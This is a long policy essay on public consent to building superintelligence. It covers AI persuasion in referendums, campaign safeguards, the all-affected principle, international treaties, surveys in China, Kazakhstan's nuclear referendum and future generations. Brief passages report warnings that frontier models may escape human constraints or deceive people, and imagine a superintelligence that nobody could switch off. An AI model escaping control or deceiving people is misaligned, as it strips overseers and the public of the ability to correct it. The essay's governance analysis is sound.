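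### AI and petitions

AI could also affect which questions reach the ballot. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent because it can draft the law, organise signature collection and tailor arguments to voters. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system backed by secret donors drafts a mass deportation law and qualifies it for the ballot in days. Thousands of fake people then argue for it online in local dialects, and it passes with 58% of the vote.

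The story is fiction, and his real examples are less conclusive. For instance, a faked recording of a candidate circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it changed the result. The evidence about signatures is better. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers used frontier models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, and to donate money. They recruited 14,779 people across two studies.

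Countries require signatures partly to check that many people care about a proposal, and the check works because collecting signatures is hard. AI might have helped the Ohio campaigners who postponed their data centre ban, and there is nothing wrong with giving a campaign with little money a better chance. But if any well-funded group can produce signatures on demand, signatures are no longer good evidence of public concern. A company that lost a vote on lifting a ban could also petition cheaply for another vote.

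### Support from dependence

People who rely on AI at work may come to support superintelligence without any advertising. Some of this support would be reasonable. Someone whose chatbot spotted a dangerous drug interaction has learned something about the benefits of AI, just as the public learned something about in vitro fertilisation from the birth of a healthy baby.

Support is different when a company gets it by using people's dependence on its product to pressure them. In July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars. The city shelved the plan within days. TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, prompting users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls annoyed legislators, and a House committee approved the bill 50–0 that same day.

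An AI company might tell users that voting against superintelligence would take away their assistant. That would be deceptive, because the Statement would leave today's chatbots legal. But there is little sign so far that using AI makes people want superintelligence. Chatbot use has grown enormously since 2022, yet American voters who are more concerned than excited about AI outnumber those who are more excited than concerned by about three to one.

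### Safeguards

American courts would probably strike down limits on campaign spending, the obvious remedy. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that Massachusetts couldn't stop companies from spending to influence referendums. Britain does limit spending, and in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership each lead campaign could spend up to £7 million. In 2018 the Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave had exceeded its limit and fined it £61,000, but the referendum result stood.

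Britain also gave each lead campaign a grant of up to £600,000, free broadcasts and a free mailing to voters. Equal public funding wouldn't stop a company from spending more, but it would ensure that voters heard from both sides, which makes one-sided advertising tolerable. It would do less to counter the influence of an AI assistant that people consulted in private every day.

Disclosure deals directly with hidden sponsorship, and it may also weaken AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. A notice that the chatbot's maker stood to profit from a yes vote might have a similar effect. But Lin's participants knew what the AI was trying to do and still changed their minds, so a notice wouldn't be enough.

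Vargiu and Nai suggest that companies should also disclose what they train their models to do, and that governments should limit political outreach by AI. For a vote on superintelligence, a reasonable rule would let chatbots answer questions about it but not raise the subject or urge people to vote either way. Independent auditors could ask each model thousands of questions from both points of view and compare the answers. David Altman also proposes independent audits, AI platforms run in the public interest, and watermarks on AI-generated content. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a balanced answer, and American companies might claim that the rule violated their free speech.

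Campaign chatbots need a separate rule, because anyone can download a small model and train it to persuade. Limiting the length and speed of their replies might remove much of AI's advantage over a human canvasser. The limit would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts. It would also deprive voters of useful information, so it makes more sense for bots that approach people than for bots that people choose to consult.

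A delay would help regardless of the source of the persuasion. If more than half of a chatbot's effect fades within a month, a second vote a year later would be a better test of lasting support than the first, as long as the campaign didn't start again.

Officials would have to enforce any campaign rules before anyone acted on the result. A fine two years after a referendum is little use if a company has already built a superintelligence, so officials should withhold a licence until auditors have checked the campaign, and a court should be able to order a new vote.

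## Whether one country can consent for the world

If Americans voted to build superintelligence, a country with about 4% of the world's people would be making a decision that could endanger or enrich everyone else. Governments disagree about whether this entitles foreigners to a say. When the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

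### What touches everyone

Foreigners who wanted a say could appeal to the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle*, by Fung and Gray, traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that everyone must approve what touches everyone similarly. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle anyone would find, but he saw problems with it. People might have a stake in their city's schools but not in its zoning, so each decision would need a different electorate. A Latin American friend had also told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

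The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 how far the principle goes:

1. Who is affected by a vote depends on its result.
2. The result depends on who votes and what the options are, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand.
3. To be safe, the electorate must include everyone whom any possible option might affect.
4. For almost any decision, that means almost everyone.

His example was a British vote on giving 5% of national income to former colonies in Africa. If only the people affected by the actual result had a right to vote, a no vote would mean that Africans never had that right, because nothing had changed for them. Yet they would have missed out on a great deal of money.

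The principle therefore leads towards giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Many philosophers would drop the principle for that reason, but Goodin accepted it as an ideal. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) sets a limit on what people may vote on, even in an ideal world where everyone has a vote. A vote to hand power permanently to a machine might well exceed that limit.

Some of Dahl's problems don't arise with superintelligence. Human extinction would affect a rice farmer in Laos as much as a programmer in California, so there would be no need for a special electorate. There would also be little need to give more votes to people with more at stake, an idea that Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. The benefits would be less equal, since the country that owned the system could tax it and others might have to pay to use it.

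The political theorist Anna Stilz objects that giving outsiders a vote can stop a group from governing itself by its own values. This is a good objection to letting Canadians vote on American schools, but it is much weaker when the group's decision might end everyone else's ability to govern themselves.

### Two narrower rules

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who have to obey the law in question. An American law that licensed a company to build superintelligence would bind people in the United States, so under this principle someone in Kenya would get no vote. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes the all-subjected and all-affected principles as the leading views, ahead of the view that people with national or cultural ties should decide together.

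But laws often apply to foreigners too. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting, piracy and terrorism. If Americans licensed their own companies and threatened to punish anyone else who tried to build superintelligence, the Kenyan would be subject to that law and should have a vote on it.

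In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that we have to settle three questions together: who votes, where the decision applies, and which issues are open to a vote. A national vote on superintelligence does badly by this standard, because one country would be voting on a decision that could affect every country.

The other rule, from international law, lets states do as they like at home without giving foreigners a vote, unless they cause serious harm abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes over farms in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state must not allow this if the harm is serious and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay for the damage.

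The three rules give different answers about an American vote to build superintelligence:

| Rule | Scientists still disagree about safety | Scientists agree that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected decides | The world decides | The world decides, because everyone's life would still change |
| Everyone subject to the law decides | Americans decide, unless the law also binds foreigners | The same |
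| No serious harm abroad | America must not build, if a grave risk counts as harm | Americans decide, unless lost jobs or lost independence abroad count as harm |

The no-harm rule largely overlaps with the Statement on Superintelligence's first condition, scientific agreement about safety, so once that condition was met, the rule would give foreigners little further protection. It is also hard to apply to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The farmers in Washington could point to damaged crops and collect compensation, but nobody could prove in advance that a superintelligence would escape.

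### Why a yes reaches further than a no

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covers the American and British bills together, but they would have very different effects. If only the British bill passed, Californian companies could carry on. Even an American ban might not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might delay superintelligence by a couple of years.

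A single country's yes can expose everyone to the risks of superintelligence. Suppose five countries are able to build it, and each has a 20% chance of voting to do so in the next ten years. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least one country says yes is 67% (1 − 0.8^5), even though each is much more likely to refuse. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the one that acts is usually the most optimistic, and it may be optimistic only because it has made the biggest mistake.

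A refusal can also harm foreigners. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If American voters rejected a safe superintelligence that could have ended the disease, those children would have had no say either. But Americans could later reverse their vote, or another country could build the system. Foreigners therefore have a claim to be heard before either decision, and a stronger claim before an approval.

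### Fallout without a vote

Governments have imposed a worldwide risk before. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered under a UN trusteeship. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next month, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The Marshallese had no vote in American elections and no power to refuse the tests, and the United States kept testing there until 1958.

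The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and more than 100 countries later joined. France and China did not join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court told France not to drop fallout on them while it considered the case, but France held more tests.

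The three governments that negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout for everyone without asking the rest of the world, and few people abroad objected. That doesn't mean they could have consented to fallout on everyone's behalf. The treaty's amendment rule didn't distinguish between reducing the risk and increasing it. Any amendment, whether it tightened or loosened the ban, needed a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. In 1991 many parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, and American opposition was enough to prevent it.

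### The geoengineering decision of 2010

The international decision most like the Statement concerns geoengineering. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which almost every country except the United States has joined, adopted it in 2010. In the text, given in the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, they ask governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and "appropriate consideration" of the risks, including social, economic and cultural ones. Small scientific studies in a controlled setting are exempt if researchers first assess their environmental effects.

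Like the Statement, the decision combines a scientific condition with a social one and doesn't assign anyone to declare them met. But it calls for considering people's interests, not getting their consent, and only "invites" governments to follow it. The parties have since noted that states' general duties about activities under their control would be "an incomplete basis for global regulation", as InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering* records. In 2024 they reaffirmed the moratorium by consensus and urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering.

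In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico that carried a little sulphur dioxide. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the next month the company launched more balloons from Nevada. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate, but the company got around Mexico's refusal by moving its launches to another country.

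### Counting countries and counting people

There are at least four ways to look for the world's consent.

Treaty ratification is the most familiar way for countries to consent jointly. A treaty binds the countries that ratify it, usually after a vote in parliament, but somebody has to choose how many ratifications are enough. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it still isn't in force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Miotti helped to write, would take effect after two ratifications. Two countries might reasonably start a ban between themselves, but they could hardly consent to superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

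A vote in the UN General Assembly would include nearly every country, but it would only be a recommendation. The Security Council can make binding decisions, though any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Parallel national referendums would come closest to real consent, because people everywhere could refuse. But every country would have to ask the same question, and some don't hold free votes. A global survey would be much easier. In 2024 the UN Development Programme asked more than 73,000 people in 77 countries about climate policy. But a survey would only consult people, and so would the world assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, unless governments agreed to obey it.

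All these methods have to count either countries or people, and the choice can reverse the result. Here is a world of ten countries, in which everybody votes on permitting superintelligence:

| | Population of each | Share voting yes | Total yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large countries | 1,400 million | 60% | 1,680 million |
| Eight small countries | 50 million | 30% | 120 million |

The proposal wins the popular vote with 1.8 billion of 3.2 billion votes, or 56%. But it loses if each country has one vote, because eight of the ten countries voted no.

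The ten most populous countries have more than half the world's people, but could lose a vote in the UN General Assembly by 183 to 10. Counting consent by country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, but counting it by person would let a few large countries decide for everyone else.

Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to change its constitution. A similar rule would be good for permitting superintelligence, and would keep the ban in place in the example above, but it would be bad for imposing a ban, since a few reluctant countries could block it and leave everyone exposed.

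### Who could lift an international ban

Published proposals give this power to far fewer people. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets up an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China, and can amend the agreement by consensus. Other countries may suggest amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Two governments that represent about a fifth of the world's people could therefore lift the ban for everyone.

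The ban would also affect countries that never joined the coalition. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, says members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against an outside project. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

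Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI and that fewer members could respond faster. They suggest some conditions for lifting the ban, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. World leaders might also want progress on unemployment and concentrated power. The paper quotes the Statement's demand for strong public buy-in, but the draft agreement includes no public vote. In *New report*, an online discussion of the proposal, someone complains that the proposal lacks an exit plan. A commenter replies that the governing body could change the rules, which is true, but the two governments would then decide whether to lift the ban.

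Under the compute-cap draft, an international agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would also research very powerful AI, so it would be judging its own readiness to build superintelligence. A third plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. That would at least leave time to organise a world vote.

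These drafts could keep most of their speed and still give other countries a say. A small council could tighten the limits on its own, but loosening them beyond an agreed point would require the two majorities.

### What people in different countries think

An American vote would be a poor guide to what the rest of the world wants. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a 2026 survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already bad for society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know, which means many Europeans could still come to see AI as either good or bad.

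Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries. Americans, Italians, Australians and Brazilians were the most worried about AI in daily life, and the share of adults who were more excited than concerned did not exceed 30% in any country, as Futurism reported. Worry about AI extends beyond rich countries. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, from Canada to Nigeria and Vietnam, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

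These questions were about AI in general, so they can't show how people would vote on superintelligence. But they suggest that Americans might be harder to persuade than most. A yes from American voters could then be a sign of wider support, but anyone who concluded that people elsewhere agreed would still be guessing.

Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share in the survey that Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* charts. The average across countries was 54%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Pew's figures for trust in the major powers to regulate AI effectively. The median across 25 countries was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with the United States and China, the two less trusted powers, and leave out the European Union.

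## Public support in authoritarian states

A vote or survey can show consent only if people can say no without fearing punishment. In China, one of the two leading AI powers, voters can't replace the government, and people who campaign against its policies may lose their jobs or go to prison. China has about 17% of the world's population, so a condition that depends on public support needs some way to account for the support of people there.

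### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that this behavior reinforces itself. People who dislike a government hear everyone else praise it, conclude that they are almost alone, and praise it too. The government can look secure until a few people speak up and the rest discover how many others share their view.

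In May 1989 East Germany announced that almost 99% of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. Officials had inflated the count, but most people did hand in their ballots unmarked, since going into the booth to cross out names drew attention. In a free election the following March, the ruling party, under a new name, won 16%.

Researchers can get around some of the fear with a list experiment. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking". The other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with, so someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed which two.

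Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the first agrees with 1.50 statements on average and the second with 2.15. Random selection makes the groups alike, so the extra 0.65 must come from the fourth statement, which means about 65% of people agree with it. If 94% say they agree when an interviewer asks directly, about 29% are probably hiding their real view.

Someone who agrees with none of the four statements reveals that they don't support the government, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would reject all at once. With groups of this size, the margin of error would also typically be about eight points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000 people.

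In June 2020, researchers ran an online list experiment with about 2,000 people in China, using quotas for age, sex, income and province. They repeated it with new respondents that November and got similar results.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
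| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

Of those who said directly that they wouldn't protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as the reason. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting. Some people may not have trusted an online survey even with the lists, so real support could be lower still.

Other experiments have found gaps of different sizes. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) reports a gap of 16 to 22 points, while *Making the List* describes an earlier face-to-face survey that found a gap of only 4. Hickel compares several of these studies in *Support for government in China* and argues that support is high even after the correction. That seems right, since 65% would be high support for many elected governments.

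### What Chinese people say about AI

In surveys, people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Queensland found that 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to a New York Times article quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a similar gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

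Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at China's two leading universities in April 2024. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed.

Support for a pause is lower in China than in America. After the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, asked people in China about it. *Survey* reports that 27.4% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models. Rethink Priorities found 51% of Americans in favour of a pause, though its question was different. In China, as in America and Britain, regulation was more popular than a pause. Almost 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

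The Chinese government is also enthusiastic about AI, so enthusiasm is the safe answer for respondents. But criticizing AI is less dangerous than criticizing Xi Jinping, so fear probably inflates these figures by less than the 29 points in the example above. Even if it inflated the KPMG figure by that much, 40% of Chinese respondents would still think the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The difference between the countries is therefore probably real.

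There are other reasons to be cautious about these surveys. Online surveys tend to miss older and rural people. A comment under *Survey* points out that the students were anonymous in the results but had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, although one of the people who ran it said the students seemed relaxed. Asterisk adds that in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. Someone who rushes to learn AI may be excited about it or terrified of unemployment.

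The larger problem is that people can like today's AI without wanting superintelligence. Chinese readers can find some of the arguments against superintelligence. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily interviewed the researcher Zeng Yi about the open letter calling for a prohibition, under a headline in favor of being slow rather than sorry. But nobody in China could run a national campaign against a superintelligence that the party had decided to build. A list experiment can uncover what people privately think, but not what they would think after hearing an open debate.

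### Ways to be heard

Chinese citizens can influence policy in several ways, but they do not have the power to refuse it. Ministries often publish draft rules and invite comments. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft on generative AI and gave people a month to respond. The draft made companies responsible for guaranteeing the accuracy of their training data, while the final version, published in July, asked them to improve it. The final version also exempted systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which matters because a superintelligence would first exist inside a company. Comments evidently can change a rule, but these changes mostly suited developers.

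Experts have a more regular role. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023 that would require a government permit for systems on a "negative list". When the government promised faster legislation this year, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried interviews with legal scholars from the academy and Peking University.

Some local governments have tried deliberation. In 2005 Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, invited about 250 randomly chosen residents to discuss and rank 30 possible building projects. The local people's congress adopted the residents' top choices, which favoured sewage works. The residents had real influence, but officials had written the list and could stop consulting them whenever they wanted.

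People can also protest, at some risk. In August 2016 thousands marched in Lianyungang, an eastern port city, after reports that a Chinese-French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel might be built there. Riot police broke up the protest on a Sunday, and the following Wednesday the city announced that it had suspended work on choosing a site, according to Sixth Tone's *Nuclear Project Suspended After Days of Protests* (2016). NS Energy reported that police banned unauthorised gatherings the same day and told people to ignore rumours.

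The protesters kept a reprocessing plant worth about $15 billion out of Lianyungang, but China has since been building smaller ones in Gansu, in the far north-west. World Nuclear News' *Reprocessing plant siting work halted in Lianyungang* had named Gansu as another possible site. It also quotes the head of the company studying sites, who said that the company would consider scientific evidence, public opinion and the local government's agreement, but that national leaders would make the final decision.

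If people who object to a government's plans face riot police, the absence of protest is evidence only that they acquiesce. This is true even when the government has given way to protests in some cities, which may give the impression that people in the others agreed to its plans.

### Chinese policy in November 2026

China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November the planning agency said it would speed up work on one and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Zhou's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that the agency wants government departments to coordinate on safety, industry bodies to agree on codes of conduct, and companies to disclose risks and report incidents. The agency also promised the public learning materials and regular science outreach to raise awareness of the ethics and risks of AI, but gave them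 no part in deciding what companies may build.

Less than two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans didn't expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that AI should remain under human control at all times.

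This is close to the worry behind the safety condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, but the essay doesn't mention public consent. It defends each sovereign country's right to govern AI in its own way, and contrasts Western concern for individual rights with an approach that balances those rights against the public interest, which the party defines.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

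### Kazakhstan's referendum

On 6 October 2024 Kazakhstan's government asked voters, "Do you agree with the construction of a nuclear power plant in Kazakhstan?" Officially 71% said yes and 26% said no, on a turnout of 64%. Yes voters made up about 45% of all registered voters. On paper, this result would meet both a two-thirds threshold and Scotland's 40% rule, and it exceeds the support recorded in most democratic votes on nuclear power.

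President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had given opponents of the nuclear power plant five weeks to campaign. Officials in 12 cities refused 45 requests to hold rallies on the day of the vote, according to *Kazakhstan*, by the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders. Police detained about 40 activists in the days before the vote, according to *Less Active, More Disappointed* (Mazorenko, Kurmangazinova and colleagues, 2024), or nearly 30, according to RFE/RL's *Amid Clampdown On Dissent, Kazakh Voters 'Support' Nuclear Power Plant*. Five of those detained, all older people, stayed in custody for almost 11 months. A court then convicted them over alleged mass unrest, sentenced them to four years of restricted freedom and banned them from public activities for five years. *Sentences Reduced for Nuclear Power Plant Opponents in Kazakhstan* (Orda.kz, 2025) reports that an appeal court upheld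 the convictions but cut the sentences to two and a half years.

Observers gave contradictory accounts of the referendum. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2024), a group of states that includes Russia, China and Kazakhstan itself, sent 13 observers, who visited 31 polling stations. They received no complaints and declared the referendum "open, free and legitimate". Mazorenko and colleagues collected the results sheets from 31 stations in several regions and found that 57% had voted no. An independent observer filmed a woman pushing a stack of ballots into a box. Another told RFE/RL that about 500 of the 2,438 voters registered at one station had come, but officials had reported a turnout of 70%. He said officials removed him after he complained.

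The 57% isn't a reliable national figure either, since independent observers could get results from only a few of the more than 10,000 polling stations, and those may have been where opposition was strongest. A telephone poll might have helped, but the election commission refused to accredit the researchers who planned one. A majority of Kazakhs may have wanted the plant, but the government made it impossible to find out, so it can't use the result as proof of their consent.

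### If people can't refuse

Some authoritarian governments have allowed voters a real refusal. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, asked voters for eight more years in power. His opponents had 15 minutes of television every night and ran their own count, and 56% of voters said no. He left the presidency in 1990. One argument that the public condition can't be met in an authoritarian state is that if a government will announce a yes whatever people want, its announcement is no evidence of what they want. That is a good reason to reject a referendum like Kazakhstan's, but it doesn't rule out every vote held under an authoritarian government.

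China could in principle hold a free vote on superintelligence, but it would need a secret ballot, a legal right to campaign against the proposal, and a count that outsiders could check. The Communist Party would probably refuse all three, because people who had voted freely on AI might ask to vote on other things. If the world had to wait for the party to allow such a vote, a ban on superintelligence could last as long as the party did, and sick people everywhere, including in China, would go without whatever help a safe superintelligence might offer.

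Another answer is that a government can earn the right to decide by governing well and responding to complaints, which political scientists call performance legitimacy. Poverty in China has fallen enormously under its current system of government, and the government sometimes changes course. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against its strict COVID-19 rules, and within weeks it dropped most of them, though the economic cost and the spread of the virus also contributed. Its defenders can add that two-thirds of the public support it even in surveys where nobody can identify individual answers.

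But people who support a government haven't agreed to everything it does, just as voters who elect a party for its housing policy haven't agreed to all its other policies. People also judge a government's performance after it acts, which works for a railway or a health policy but not for a decision that nobody can reverse. And a government responds to its people partly because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the police. A superintelligence could do much of that work, so the government might lose this reason to listen just when people most wanted to object. Good performance may keep the public calm for a while, which satisfies the stability argument, but it can't replace consent.

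### Asking only where people can answer

The remaining option is to require public consent only in democracies, where governments can obtain it. The objection is that this would give authoritarian states the lead. Suppose the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, and Americans take three years to approve a superintelligence that scientists already consider safe. China could build its own two and a half years before the United States had permission to start.

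While scientists still disagree about safety, the objection has less force because, as Tegmark said, the party doesn't want to lose control either. Some Chinese experts share the worry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Turing Award winner Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The Chinese and US governments could both hold back without a referendum. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the two countries should slow the race together. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

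Once scientists know how to build a superintelligence safely, fear of losing control will no longer restrain China. Voters can still weigh the danger of a Chinese lead for themselves, and they might decide that it outweighs their other worries and vote yes. That danger is a reason to hold the vote quickly, perhaps before the technology is ready, not a reason to exclude the public. But a government can't promise voters that refusing will have no downside while a rival keeps building.

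A treaty could remove most of that disadvantage. Neither country would build a superintelligence until both had authorised it, America by a public vote and China by whatever procedure its government used. If American voters refused, the treaty would bar China from building one too. China's government might dislike giving foreign voters that power, but it could block America in the same way.

China's signature on such a treaty would bind the Chinese state without showing that the Chinese public agreed. If Americans refused to allow superintelligence, Chinese citizens would get some protection from a decision they had no part in. If Americans consented, the decision would be left to a Chinese government that its citizens can't remove. It would be more honest to record that government's approval as its own permission than as the agreement of 1.4 billion people.

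## Consent on behalf of future generations

People in China can't safely refuse superintelligence if their government wants it. Most of the people who will be alive in 2100 haven't been born yet, so they can't refuse it at all. About 130 million babies are born each year, so 20 years after any vote, about 2.6 billion people born since would have had no part in it.

The same is true of ordinary laws, but later voters can usually undo them. In 2016, Britons who had been too young to vote in the 1975 referendum on Europe helped reverse its result. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years, a period he calculated from tables of life expectancy.

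Most irreversible decisions still leave later generations in charge. If a government floods a valley to build a dam, its citizens' grandchildren lose the valley but can decide everything else for themselves. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule or switch off might take away future generations' power to decide anything important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power between generations. People in 2200 will never be able to do anything to us, whereas a weak group today may become strong enough to settle its grievances with the people who wronged it.

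### The non-identity problem

It seems obvious that a reckless decision could wrong future people. The trouble is that the decision may also determine which people there are. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, published in 1983:

1. A community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for 200 years, but the risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime.
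2. The community picks the risky policy, and two centuries later it causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.
3. The policy has also changed the details of everyone's lives, so people have married different partners and conceived children at different times. A child conceived a month later is a different child.
4. After 200 years, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy.
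5. If the victims' lives were worth living, the risky policy was therefore not worse for any of them.

This is the non-identity problem. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more recent example, a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange scheme may have led to more than a million babies.

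Superintelligence would disrupt people's lives far more than a student exchange. Suppose people in 2200 live comfortably under a system none of them can overrule, and they complain that we gave away their right to govern themselves. We could answer that they would never have existed if we had refused to build superintelligence.

Parfit didn't accept that kind of answer. He imagined two medical programmes that would each result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with the same disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children are born instead. He thought the programmes equally worthwhile, which suggests that it doesn't matter whether the healthy children are the same ones who would otherwise have been born disabled. He believed a choice can be wrong even if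 it is worse for nobody, though he admitted he had no adequate reply to those who disagree.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other philosophers have redefined harm so that an act can harm people by leaving them below a level they are entitled to, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed. If that level includes self-government, the people of 2200 have a good complaint.

Human extinction is a harder case for both views. Parfit limited his principle to choices where the same number of people would live either way, and people who never exist can't fall below any level. But extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which is reason enough to avoid it.

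### Three substitutes for consent

Hypothetical consent is a poor substitute for asking people who can answer for themselves, but future people are more like an unconscious patient whose surgeon has to guess what the patient would want. Shrader-Frechette (2000) argues in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity* that debates about nuclear waste go wrong partly because they ignore the conditions under which one generation may consent for another.

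The non-identity problem makes this sort of consent too easy to get. People who owe their lives to a decision and are glad to be alive will probably say they would have agreed to it. The victims of Parfit's risky policy might say so too. But someone can be glad an act happened and still have a complaint about it, as a child conceived during an affair might.

If the living act as trustees for future generations, they don't have to guess what those generations would say. A woman who looks after her nephew's inheritance can spend some of it on his education, but she can't bet it on a horse, even at good odds. Similarly, the living might hold self-government in trust and have a duty to pass it on. The objection is that the nephew can take his aunt to court when he grows up, whereas future people can't sue or replace us, so we would be judging our own conduct as trustees.

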